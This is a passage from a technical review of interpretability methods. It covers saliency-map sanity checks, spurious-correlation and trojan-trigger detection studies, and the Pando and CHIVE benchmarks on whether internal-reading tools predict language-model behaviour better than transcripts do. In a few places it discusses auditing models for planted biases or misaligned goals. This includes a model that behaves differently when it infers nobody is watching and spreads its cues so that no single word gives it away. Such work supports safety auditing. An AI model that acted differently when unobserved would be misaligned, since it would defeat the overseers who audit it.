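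Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which draws a coarser map from the gradient at the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradient values on the way back through each ReLU, failed. Its maps hardly changed however many layers the researchers randomised. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no model or training data. An edge detector outlines a bird neatly, so someone who expects the model to rely on the bird will probably find the map convincing.

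The result for Integrated Gradients depended on whether the researchers kept the signs of the scores. When they did, the correlation between the old and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. When they ignored the signs, the maps stayed similar, and the bird's outline was still visible after several blocks of layers were random. Part of the reason is that the formula multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$. With a black baseline, every black pixel scores zero whatever the weights are, so the shapes in the picture still appear in the map.

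*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes how much a failure on these tests means, because the result depends on the task. When each picture contained two objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object, and its map looked different from a random network's. A method that failed the original test may therefore still be useful. Passing is also weak evidence that a method is useful for debugging, because a map can depend on the network's weights without pointing to the fault.

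### Birds on sky, dogs on bamboo

In their 2020 debugging tests, Adebayo and colleagues pasted every bird in a training set onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. A network trained on these images could tell empty skies from empty bamboo forests with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds. They then made maps with 15 attribution methods and compared them with a mask marking the background, using structural similarity, a measure of how alike two images look. Identical images score 1 and random ones score close to 0.

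The scores ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, which suggests that all the methods found the background. But the mask made high scores easier to get, because the researchers had weighted it by each method's own map of the same background without the animal. Against a plain mask with all the weight on the background, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 and the other two scored below 0.08. One of those two, VarGrad, had the highest score against the first mask.

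The methods did worse on other bugs. The researchers flipped 10% of the training labels and compared the map for each mislabelled picture with the map from a network that had learned the correct label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, so an engineer could not have told from the map that the label was wrong. Networks trained on the wrong kind of data also gave maps that looked like those from a correctly trained network. For pictures of clothes, the gradient maps from a network trained on handwritten digits had a similarity of 0.70 to those from a network trained on clothes, although the two networks' pixel rankings were almost uncorrelated.

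Fifty-four people then played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw pictures, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend each model for sale.

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bug | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

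These ratings are medians. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the picture. Most participants noticed that the maps for the background-reliant model did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended the model anyway. Participants rejected the other faulty models more firmly, mainly because the predictions were wrong, which they could have seen without a map. They were judging dog breeds, and people might rely more on maps when they can't check the answers themselves.

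### A tag the engineer does not know about

Everyone who ran the bird and dog tests knew that the background was the fault. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examine what happens when the user doesn't know the fault. Their example is an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a tag the hospital puts on its images.

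The researchers trained models on knee X-rays, dog photographs, and hand X-rays, which the models sorted into five stages of bone development. They added one of three spurious signals to each training set: a tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. The signal appeared only in images of one class. For example, every pre-puberty hand X-ray had the tag.

To make sure that a model had really picked up the signal, they defined a spurious score. Let $f(x)$ be the class that the model predicts for image $x$, let $x \oplus c$ be the same image with signal $c$ added, and let $j$ be the class that had the signal in training. The score is

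$$\mathrm{SC}_{c,j} = P\big(f(x \oplus c) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

Suppose a model places 100 hand images in classes other than "pre-puberty". If adding the tag switches 90 of them to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. The researchers called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class. The score is based only on the model's behaviour, so the explanations can be checked against it.

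They then compared maps, again by structural similarity, in three ways:

- The known-signal measure compares a spurious model's map of an image containing the signal with a mask that marks only the signal. A high score is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares the maps that a spurious and a normal model give for the same clean image. A high score is bad, because the engineer would see nothing unusual.
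- The false-alarm measure compares the maps that the two models give for an image containing the signal. A high score is bad, because the normal model then seems to rely on the signal too. A variant compares the normal model's map directly with the mask.

The scores for the hand X-rays were as follows.

| Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
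| Known signal, tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Known signal, blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern, tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm, tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Normal model's map against the mask, tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

Adebayo and colleagues treat similarity scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. By that scale, the methods detect a tag when run on a tagged image, but they miss the blur even when run on a blurred one. No method scored above 0.35 on the blur in any of the three tasks.

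The false alarms are a more serious problem for the engineer. On the dog photographs, the gradient map matched the tag with a score of 0.71 when the model relied on the tag and 0.76 when it did not, so an engineer who sees the tag highlighted learns little about whether the model uses it. The widest gap for any method on any of the three tasks was 0.67 versus 0.46, for Integrated Gradients on the hands.

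The paper also concludes that the methods give no warning when the signal is unknown, but its numbers support this less clearly. Only Guided Backpropagation gave similar maps for spurious and normal models on clean images, with similarity scores of 0.64 to 0.75 for the tag and the blur. The other three methods' maps were only weakly similar, with scores between 0.22 and 0.42. Still, it's hard to see how the engineer could use this difference, because she has no normal model to compare hers with. Two normal models might also give maps that differ this much, which the measure doesn't check. And a map of an untagged hand cannot point to the tag, so even if the map looked odd to her, she would have to guess the cause.

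### Concepts and training images

The same study tested TCAV, a concept-based method. When the researchers supplied tags or stripes as the concept, TCAV detected the model's reliance on them, and it raised fewer false alarms than the heat maps. It missed the reliance on blur even when they tested for it. When they supplied only concepts a radiologist would think of, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores of spurious and normal models showed no statistically significant difference.

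An engineer could try to generate the concepts automatically with ACE, a method that cuts images into segments and treats groups of similar segments as concepts. Its segmentation step picked out the tag in only 25% of the images the researchers tried, and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

Influence methods could also expose the tag if the engineer started from a tagged image, because many of the top-ranked training images would have tags too. But a common check on these rankings, the share of top-ranked images that belong to the test image's true class, was falsely reassuring. The share rose when the model relied on the tag, probably because all the tagged images belonged to one class.

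For visible signals, Adebayo and colleagues advise engineers to take an image that contains the suspected signal and explain the output class that the signal is supposed to favour. This is a sensible way to check a signal the engineer already suspects. An engineer with no specific suspicion has to come across an image containing the signal by chance, explain the right class, and then recognise the signal as the fault among everything else the map highlights.

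### What 200 people made of the explanations

The study ended with an experiment on 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers told a randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and left the others uninformed. Everyone rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, again from 1 to 5. The table gives the medians.

| Explanation | Normal model, uninformed | Normal model, informed | Spurious model, uninformed | Spurious model, informed |
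|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

No explanation led people to reject the spurious model if they didn't know what kind of fault to look for. Among people who did know, only those given TCAV rejected it, and SmoothGrad didn't help.

The explanations had some effect on uninformed participants, who gave the spurious model a median rating of 3 with any of the explanations and 4 without one. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and participants shown influence rankings gave the normal model a 3 as well. About a quarter of the participants had no familiarity with machine learning, so a team of specialists might do better. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* had already found something similar with a smaller group, who noticed that a map looked odd but hesitated to act on it.

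### Conspicuous features light up anyway

The best-known case of a heat map exposing an unsuspected bug is from 2019, when Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a horse classifier. The map highlighted a photographer's watermark that appeared on many of the horse pictures. In *Feature salience* (2026), Clark, Oliveira and colleagues tested whether such a map is evidence that the model uses the watermark.

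They collected 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the set. In the first, a translucent watermark covered part of 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. In the second, it appeared on half the pictures of each animal, so it didn't help tell them apart. The third had no watermarks. Networks trained on the first version relied on the watermark. Their AUROC, a measure of accuracy on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped being informative.

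The researchers then measured how much importance five attribution methods gave to the watermarked area, relative to the whole picture. Whether the test picture had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation, while what the network had learned about watermarks explained at most 3%. The watermark stood out even in maps from networks that had never seen one in training, and the maps resembled the output of an edge filter, as some had in 2018. Lapuschkin's group had used one of the five methods, with the same settings, on the horse classifier. They may well have been right about it, but their map would probably have looked much the same if they had been wrong.

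Clark and colleagues took absolute values before measuring importance. This removes the sign, which was the part of Integrated Gradients that responded to the model in the 2018 tests, so someone who kept the signs might learn more. But the usual saliency map also removes them, so the test fairly represents what most people look at.

### Building the trigger from scratch

A heat map can highlight only what is in the image, so attribution methods can't find a bug if its trigger appears in none of the engineer's images. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) think this partly explains why explanation methods have so rarely found bugs that nobody knew about.

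They trained 12 triggers into a network that sorts pictures into 1,000 classes. Four were small patches, such as a smiley that makes the network answer "bullfrog". Four were styles applied to the whole picture, such as the texture of wood grain. The other four were ordinary objects, such as a fork that could make the network answer "cicada". The patches and styles worked on 82% to 100% of test images, and the objects on 31% to 43%.

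The researchers first gave 16 attribution methods an easy test, using pictures that contained a patch and measuring how well each method's map matched the patch's location. Only occlusion consistently did better than an edge detector. Occlusion slides a square over the picture and records how far the probability of the predicted class falls. Five other methods, including plain gradients and LIME, did modestly better than the edge detector on average.

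Feature synthesis worked better and needed less help. It constructs a picture that pushes the network towards a chosen answer, rather than explaining an existing picture. For "cicada", it should produce something fork-like, and the engineer doesn't need a picture of a fork to start with. The researchers tested seven existing methods and two new ones, each on 100 people who saw the synthetic pictures and tried to pick the trigger from eight options. With the best method, people were right 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. No method helped people identify the style triggers.

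One of the new methods also found bugs that nobody had planted. It searches a large collection of natural pictures for ones that fool the network when pasted into another picture. Pasting in a cat could make an ordinary classifier label an envelope a "carton", and pasting in a young child could make it label a tandem bicycle a "tricycle". The researchers still had to choose the pair of classes, and the method worked best when the classes were easily confused. When the pair was an item of clothing and a traffic-related object, only one natural picture in 1,000 fooled the network at least half the time.

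A public competition then used the same network. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, report that one entry beat the 49% record. They had hidden four more object triggers, which contestants had to name without a list of options. Two of the five entries named all four: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant.

This is the best result so far for finding a signal when nobody has told the searcher what it is. One of the two entries, Angus Nicolson's TextCAVs, is a version of TCAV that defines concepts by words instead of example pictures. A language model supplied a long list of candidate words, and the method ranked them by how much more the faulty network responded to each than a clean network did. In effect, it quickly checked many named candidates instead of searching for an unnamed signal.

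The other successful entry, by Jieun Yun and colleagues, also used a clean network for comparison, and contestants knew which wrong label each trigger produced. Someone auditing a model for a misaligned goal may have neither a clean network nor a known wrong output, a point Charlie Steiner raised when objecting to the analogy between trojans and deception. Casper and colleagues add that networks tend to learn planted triggers very strongly, so real bugs are probably harder to find. The styles remained undetected in the competition too. Like the blur, they have no particular location in the picture, which makes them hard to highlight and recognise.

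### Would a better choice of method help?

A defender of heat maps could reply that these studies averaged good methods with bad ones, or tested the wrong ones. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) makes a case of this kind. The usual way to check an attribution is to delete the features it ranks highest and measure how far the model's score falls. In one example, a model had correctly judged a piece of program code to be vulnerable. Deleting the fifth of the words that the gradient ranked highest lowered the score by 72%, but deleting a random fifth lowered it by 88%. Code with words missing is unlike anything the model saw in training, so almost any deletion disrupts its output, which makes the check worthless.

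Their alternative avoids deletions. In one of three tests, they gradually train a network to respond to a planted trigger and save copies along the way. Let $P$ be the sequence of probabilities that the copies give to the trigger's label, and $S$ the share of the trigger that each copy's map covers with its top 10% of pixels. If the method is faithful, the two should rise together, so its score is their correlation:

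$$\rho(P,S) = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(P,S)}{\sigma_P\,\sigma_S}$$

In one example the plain gradient scored 0.979 and LIME 0.607.

They then tried this on a bug much like the one with birds and dogs. They trained a network on images that showed aeroplanes only on coasts and cats only in bedrooms. It was right 90% of the time on backgrounds alone but 58% of the time on objects alone. Integrated SmoothGrad-Squared did better than Integrated Gradients on the new tests, and its map also matched a mask of the background more closely, with a similarity of 0.81 against 0.25.

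So the choice of method can matter a lot when the bug is known. But He and colleagues had planted the background, and they did not try the debugging task on people or on an unnamed signal. They also had no second network that ignored the background, so they could not detect false alarms. The ranking of methods also doesn't seem to carry over from one network to another. Integrated Gradients scored 0.70 against the plain background mask for birds and dogs, while SmoothGrad-Squared, a close relative of the winner here, scored 0.06. The two groups may have prepared their maps differently, but an engineer still can't look up which method to trust. Trying another method is also unlikely to help where the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies, since it covers every complete and linear attribution.

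Nearly all of this evidence comes from image classifiers. Jasmijn Bastings and colleagues ran a similar test on text classifiers in 2021 and found that a method's success depended on the task and the kind of spurious signal. Large language models raise further problems.

### Errors at a new hospital

The largest recent test used real errors instead of planted ones. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on chest X-rays from one American hospital and tested them at that hospital, at Stanford, and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions about whether an image showed a given condition. When a network reported a condition, it was wrong between 47% and 66% of the time, depending on the network and the site.

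The researchers scored how strongly each heat map concentrated on the chest by dividing the share of the map's weight inside the chest region by that region's share of the picture. A map spread evenly over the picture scores 1. If maps expose errors, those for correct reports should score higher than those for wrong ones. At the training hospital, the map for a correct report scored higher than the map for a wrong one 48% of the time for one network and 52% for the other, which is roughly chance. The networks' own confidence was higher for the correct report 65% and 66% of the time.

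Adding the map score to a detector based on confidence never raised that detector's AUROC by more than 0.011 at any site. For one of the networks, maps that concentrated more on the chest were associated with slightly more errors at the training hospital, once the researchers allowed for confidence, but with fewer errors in Hanoi, so a rule learned at one hospital would mislead at the other.

The GradCAM maps in this study easily passed the 2018 randomisation test, so they depended on what the networks had learned, but they didn't indicate which decisions were wrong. The chest score is a crude summary, though. A network that relies on a chest drain, a known shortcut in such models, would score well because the drain is in the right region, whereas a radiologist studying the map might notice the drain.

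### Looking at many maps together

According to *RoentMod* (2025), which tests medical models with synthetic X-rays, saliency maps have exposed visible shortcuts in such models, but experts had to go through large sets of maps by hand. Radiologists can't do this for hundreds of thousands of maps. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) similarly criticizes most analyses for going image by image and assuming a person can see the cue. It proposes an automated audit of a whole dataset to locate candidate regions.

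Combining saliency maps seems to help in some cases. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) summarized maps across many images and detected shortcuts that appeared in only a small fraction of them. This reduces the need to come across a tagged image by chance. But the method relies on dividing each image into meaningful segments, so it would probably struggle with blur, as ACE did.

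An older method called SpRAy clusters similar heat maps, in the hope that each cluster corresponds to one of the model's strategies, such as recognising horses by the watermark. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, used it to sort training images by whether they contained the spurious signal. It worked poorly when the features were complex or when very few images broke the pattern. In their tests, explanations were more useful for repairing models, and correction methods that use explanations generally outperformed those that don't. The most consistent of these methods alters images just enough to change the model's answer, then trains the model on the altered images.

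For text classifiers, *UNMASK* (2026) starts from a list of candidate features and checks each one against the model's behaviour. Suppose feature $b$ usually goes with label $y_k$. The first step is to collect the training examples that contain the feature but have a different correct label $y$, and measure how often the model's prediction $\hat{y}$ is $y_k$ anyway:

$$r_{\text{present}}(b) = P\big(\hat{y} = y_k \;\big|\; b(x) = 1,\; y \neq y_k\big)$$

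If this rate is significantly higher than the rate for examples without the feature, the candidate goes on to further tests. For the word "Posting" in the atheism classifier, the check would use the few posts about Christianity that contain it. A model that ignores the word should do no worse on those posts than on others, and testing this doesn't require interpreting a heat map. But the check needs some examples that break the pattern, and the CoinRun agent's training levels had none because the coin was always beside the wall.

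## Do the tools predict a language model's behaviour better than its transcript does?

A language model gives an investigator much more to read than an image classifier does. Its transcript, which is the prompt and everything the model wrote in reply, may contain its reasons, and the investigator can ask for more. A tool that reads the model's internals is useful only if it adds to what the investigator can learn this way. Researchers call this benefit uplift and measure it by how much better an investigator does with the tool than without it, given the same other information. Two groups measured uplift carefully in 2026, one using rules they had planted in small models and the other using odd behaviour from ordinary conversations.

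### When asking would have been enough

A white-box tool can seem to help when plain questioning would have revealed the same thing. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this problem the elicitation confounder in *Pando*. Suppose a bank's language model turns down loan applications from one postcode, and an investigator discovers this with a sparse autoencoder. If the model would have answered "because of the postcode" to anyone who asked, the investigator didn't need the tool.

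They also prove a limit on what a tool can add. Let $D$ be the inputs and answers the investigator has already seen, $V$ any explanation the model gave, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new input, and $Y$ the model's yes-or-no answer to it. Write $A_0$ for the accuracy of the best possible predictor that knows $D$, $V$ and $X$, and $A_W$ for the accuracy of the best one that also knows $W$. The gain from the tool then has these limits:

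$$0 \le A_W - A_0 \le \sqrt{\frac{I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}{2}}$$

The conditional mutual information $I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)$ measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the answer for someone who already knows $D$, $V$ and $X$. If it is zero, the tool cannot improve the predictions.

The left side holds because a predictor can always ignore $W$. The proof of the right side starts from the best predictor, which picks the more likely answer. Its accuracy therefore depends on how far the probability of "yes" is from one half. The tool can raise accuracy by at most the average distance it moves that probability, and Pinsker's inequality bounds this distance in terms of mutual information.

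The limit allows a gain of five percentage points when the mutual information is only 0.005 in natural units, out of a maximum of about 0.69 for a yes-or-no answer. The left side also assumes an ideal predictor, but a real investigator who believes a misleading output can do worse with a tool than without one.

Some popular tests of explanation tools don't require the tool. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) examined methods in which one language model puts another's activations into words. A typical test takes activations from a prompt that mentions a country and asks which currency the country uses. The better of two methods answered 64% of such questions correctly with a Llama model. The same Llama model scored 64% when it read only the prompt and the question. With a Ministral model, reading the text was better,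 at 68% against 61%.

Li and colleagues then trained a model to reconstruct the prompt from the activations. On most of the six kinds of question, answers based on the reconstructed text were about as accurate as those from the activations. When the describing model knew facts that the described model did not, its descriptions often contained its own knowledge. A fluent description of activations may therefore reflect the prompt or the describing model's knowledge.

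The confounder also affects audits. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in a set of clinical models and had an AI agent look for them. The more often a model stated its bias in its written reasoning, the more often the agent found it with black-box tools alone (correlation 0.79).

### A rule planted in 720 models

Zhong and colleagues designed their benchmark, also called Pando, to control what questioning can reveal. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, to answer yes or no according to randomly chosen decision trees. Each input describes a car to buy, a film to watch, or a request to an AI system that might violate a policy. An input has ten fields, such as a car's price, colour and fuel economy, and a tree uses between one and four of them. One of the simplest rules is to answer yes for any car that does 32 miles per gallon or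 less. The researchers kept only models that followed their rule on more than 95% of validation inputs.

Training also taught a third of the models to add a true explanation to each answer, a third to answer without explaining, and a third to give the right answer with a false explanation. The false explanations came from a different tree that shared no fields with the real one. The researchers get an explanation from a model by starting its reply with "yes, because" or "no, because" and letting it continue, which is called prefilling.

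Two language models act as the investigator in this experiment. GPT-5.1 receives ten random inputs, the studied model's answers to them, and one tool's output on the same inputs, then writes a rule for predicting the answers. GPT-4.1 applies the rule to 90 other inputs, and the score is the share of the studied model's answers it predicts correctly. The ten inputs and the instructions are the same for every tool, so a difference in score should come from the tool's output.

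Two of the tools are feature attributions. The simpler one takes the gradient of the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" with respect to each word of the input, and adds up the sizes of these gradients for each field. The other uses relevance patching, which Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, developed as a cheap substitute for an experiment called activation patching. In activation patching, researchers run a model on a prompt $x$, overwrite the activation of one component $n$ with its value from another prompt $x'$, and measure how the output changes. This shows directly whether the component matters, but it takes a separate run for every component. A common shortcut estimates the effect from the gradient of an output measure $\mathcal{L}$:

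$$\hat{c}(n) = \big(n(x') - n(x)\big)^{\top}\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}$$

Gradients in deep networks are noisy, so the estimate can be badly wrong. Relevance patching replaces the gradient with a coefficient $\rho$ from a modified backward pass, which treats some of the network's non-linear parts as constants. For example, many language models contain functions of the form $x\,\Phi(x)$. Relevance patching holds $\Phi(x)$ fixed, so the backward pass uses the ratio of output to input instead of the slope at $x$.

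Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared relevance patching and the gradient estimate with real activation patching on 100 pairs of sentences about who gave an object to whom. For one type of layer in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.956 for relevance patching and 0.006 for the gradient estimate. In their benchmark, Zhong and colleagues use relevance patching's modified backward pass to score the words of the input, which makes it a feature attribution method with a more reliable gradient.

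### What the tools added

The table gives the percentage of answers that the investigator predicted correctly, averaged over all the trees and the three kinds of input.

| Extra information | Model gives no explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Prefilled explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
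| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking the models worked better than any tool when they had learned to explain themselves truthfully. When their explanations were absent or false, the gradient methods scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than using no tool. No other white-box tool added more than half a point. Most scored within about a point of using no tool, but circuit tracing, which maps how internal features feed into each other to produce the answer, scored about 2 points lower in two of the columns.

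The last column matters most to an auditor, because a model that hides something may also explain itself falsely. In that column, the investigator did 5.6 points better with relevance patching than with the model's own account. The prefilled explanations, unlike any of the tools, also led the investigator to name fields from the false rule more often than chance.

The gains are small, though. Each score has a 90% confidence interval of about two points either way, so the plain gradient's lead is convincing mainly because it appears in all three columns. Much of that lead may also be achievable without looking inside the model. Zhong and colleagues wrote a program that generates 200,000 random decision trees, discards those that contradict the ten examples, and predicts by a vote among the rest. It scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three columns, about the same as the gradient. The program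 has the advantage of being built for rules that are trees, but this uses information about the rule's form, not the model's internals.

No method did well on complicated rules. When the tree used four fields, all the language-model investigators scored between 56% and 61%, where guessing would give about 50%. Relevance patching still helped them identify the fields, even when they could not recover the exact thresholds. Zhong and colleagues measured this with F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of named fields that belong to the rule with the share of the rule's fields that the investigator named. On four-field rules, relevance patching raised F1 from 34.0 to 56.7. It also helped more when examples were scarce, leading by about 10 points in accuracy when the investigator saw three examples instead of ten.

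The researchers then gave an AI coding agent about 25 hours to build a better investigator. It tried 78 versions, including many based on SAE features, attention weights and probes, and discarded more than half of them. Its best version beat relevance patching by 1 to 2 points, mostly within the margin of error, and found no new source of information inside the model.

### Seeing a field and using it

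To find out why most of the tools failed, Zhong and colleagues examined the scores each tool gave to individual fields in 80 of the car models. They asked how much of the variation in these scores depends on which field is being scored (colour or brand, say), how much more on the field's value, and how much more on whether the model's rule uses the field.

| Method | Which field it is | Its value | Whether the rule uses it |
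|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradient | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| SAE features, ranked by distinctiveness | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| SAE features, ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Only the last column helps to predict the answer. A logit-lens score depends largely on the field's name, and would be much the same for a model that ignores that field. In one example, the rule was to say yes to used cars. The SAE features included readable ones for the car's condition, which the rule used, but also for BMWs, model years and vehicle safety. All of these are in the prompt, and the features would probably activate in a model judging cars by any rule. In the same example, relevance patching ranked condition first, but only narrowly ahead of price.

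Clark and colleagues found a similar problem in image classifiers, where heat maps highlight a watermark whether or not the network uses it. In the language models, however, the gradient methods respond to whether a field is used. In an analysis of all ten fields, they separated used from unused fields well for each one, while the SAE scores did no better than chance.

The result may somewhat understate how well SAEs can perform. In a forum post about *Pando*, one of the researchers says they did not retrain the SAEs, the logit lens or the circuit tracer on the fine-tuned models, partly because of the cost. An SAE trained on the original Gemma may have no feature for a rule that the model learned later. Auditors often have to use such off-the-shelf tools, so the comparison is still realistic, but it can't show that better SAEs would fail too.

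### Why the planted rule is more like a bug

The policy scenario is a limited test for misaligned goals, even though its fields include the level of oversight and whether logging is on. A model could learn to say yes whenever logging is off, but the prompt states that logging is off, so a tool only has to point at those words, just as a heat map of the wolf classifier has to point at the snow. A real model that behaves differently when nobody is watching might infer that it is unobserved from scattered hints, leaving no single word for an attribution to highlight. The planted rule also determines one answer at a time, while a misaligned goal shows up as the same outcome reached in different ways.

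An engineer could solve most of these cases without any explanation method by changing one field at a time and asking the model again. Zhong and colleagues made their answer key this way. They gave each field 10,000 random values while keeping the others fixed, and counted it as relevant if the output changed more than 1% of the time. The coding agent also proposed changing the inputs, but the researchers told it this was against the rules. The restriction makes sense in a test of tools, since changing the inputs freely would make the tools unnecessary. The measured gains therefore apply to an investigator who can see ten of the model's answers but cannot ask for more.

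The forum post draws a similar conclusion about the positive result. Its author trusts the negative results more, because the gradient methods may do worse in a real audit, where the fields that decide the answer may not correspond so neatly to words in the prompt. The post also criticises earlier comparisons, such as AuditBench (a collection of models with planted behaviours), for giving some methods many more queries than others.

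### Odd behaviour in ordinary conversations

The other benchmark uses behaviours that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built CHIVE, an automated pipeline that finds strange behaviour in a language model's responses and experiments on the prompt to find the cause. The work came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. Most of the prompts are from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots.

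In one case, Gemma-3-27B was explaining code containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random fraction by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma wrote that it returns 2 to 9, and made this kind of error in 26 of 30 responses. When the pipeline renamed the parameters `a` and `b` and changed nothing else, the error appeared in 1 of 30. With the names `upper` and `lower`, it appeared about 57% of the time. Adding a comment that explained what the parameters actually do lowered the rate only to 73%. The model was apparently relying on the names rather than the arithmetic, much as the text classifier had relied on the word "Posting".

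The pipeline first collects 30 responses to each prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 looks for something unexpected in them and writes a yes-or-no question that defines the behaviour. It then edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways, and another model applies the same question to 30 new responses to each edited prompt. A separate check scores how well the experiments support the proposed cause. Karvonen and colleagues rely only on the measured effects of the edits, because the written explanation may be partly wrong.

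These effects supply the test questions. Each question is a claim that a certain edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points and as false if it changed the rate by 15 or less. The pipeline drops everything in between. The false claims are plausible, because they come from ideas the investigating model chose to test. Filtering out vague causes, edits that changed several things at once and effects that did not repeat left 1,294 claims about Gemma.

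A language model then reads the transcript and the claim and estimates the probability that the claim is true. It may also have up to five uses of a tool that reads Gemma's activations. The researchers tried three tools: an SAE with a description of each feature; an activation oracle, which answers questions in English about activations; and a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in free text. Scores are AUROC, so 0.5 is chance.

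| Model making the prediction | Transcript only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on the transcript in any row. Gemini did much worse with the natural-language autoencoder, which shows how far a real investigator can fall below the zero in Zhong and colleagues' inequality. Karvonen and colleagues found no uplift when they varied the number of tool calls and the amount of output per call, or when they had Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the instructions for each tool. They also found none when they repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on a version of that model that reasons before answering, or on all 4,433 claims about Gemma without the filters.

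### Cause and coincidence in the tool outputs

The tools did influence the predictions. Gemma had recommended a model called MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. From the transcript alone, Opus estimated a 0.50 probability that Gemma would change its answer if the prompt said the chatbot must reply in natural language. The autoencoder's descriptions contained nothing about whether MiniLM can generate text, so Opus lowered its estimate to 0.25, and Gemma indeed did not change its answer.

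In another case, the autoencoder misled Opus. A user asked about the goals that streamers set on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly mentioned famous streamers, so Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

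The autoencoder's helpful and misleading outputs roughly cancelled out. It changed Opus's answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, and more than four fifths of these changes were towards "no effect". Accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones.

Karvonen and colleagues blame the lack of causal information in the outputs. The outputs almost always mention the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but a reader can see both in the transcript. The autoencoder's output explicitly linked the two for only three of 479 claims where the edit did matter. Weaker hints of a link appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Adding these hints to a prediction based on the transcript raised AUROC by 0.001.

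This fits the decision-tree finding that SAE features and the logit lens mostly reflect what is in the prompt. It does not show whether activations lack the causal information or the tools fail to extract it. CHIVE did not include gradients or relevance patching, the only white-box methods that helped with the trees, so their value for natural behaviour is untested. It also excluded steering and activation patching, because a predictor that can intervene on the model could come close to running the experiment it is supposed to predict.

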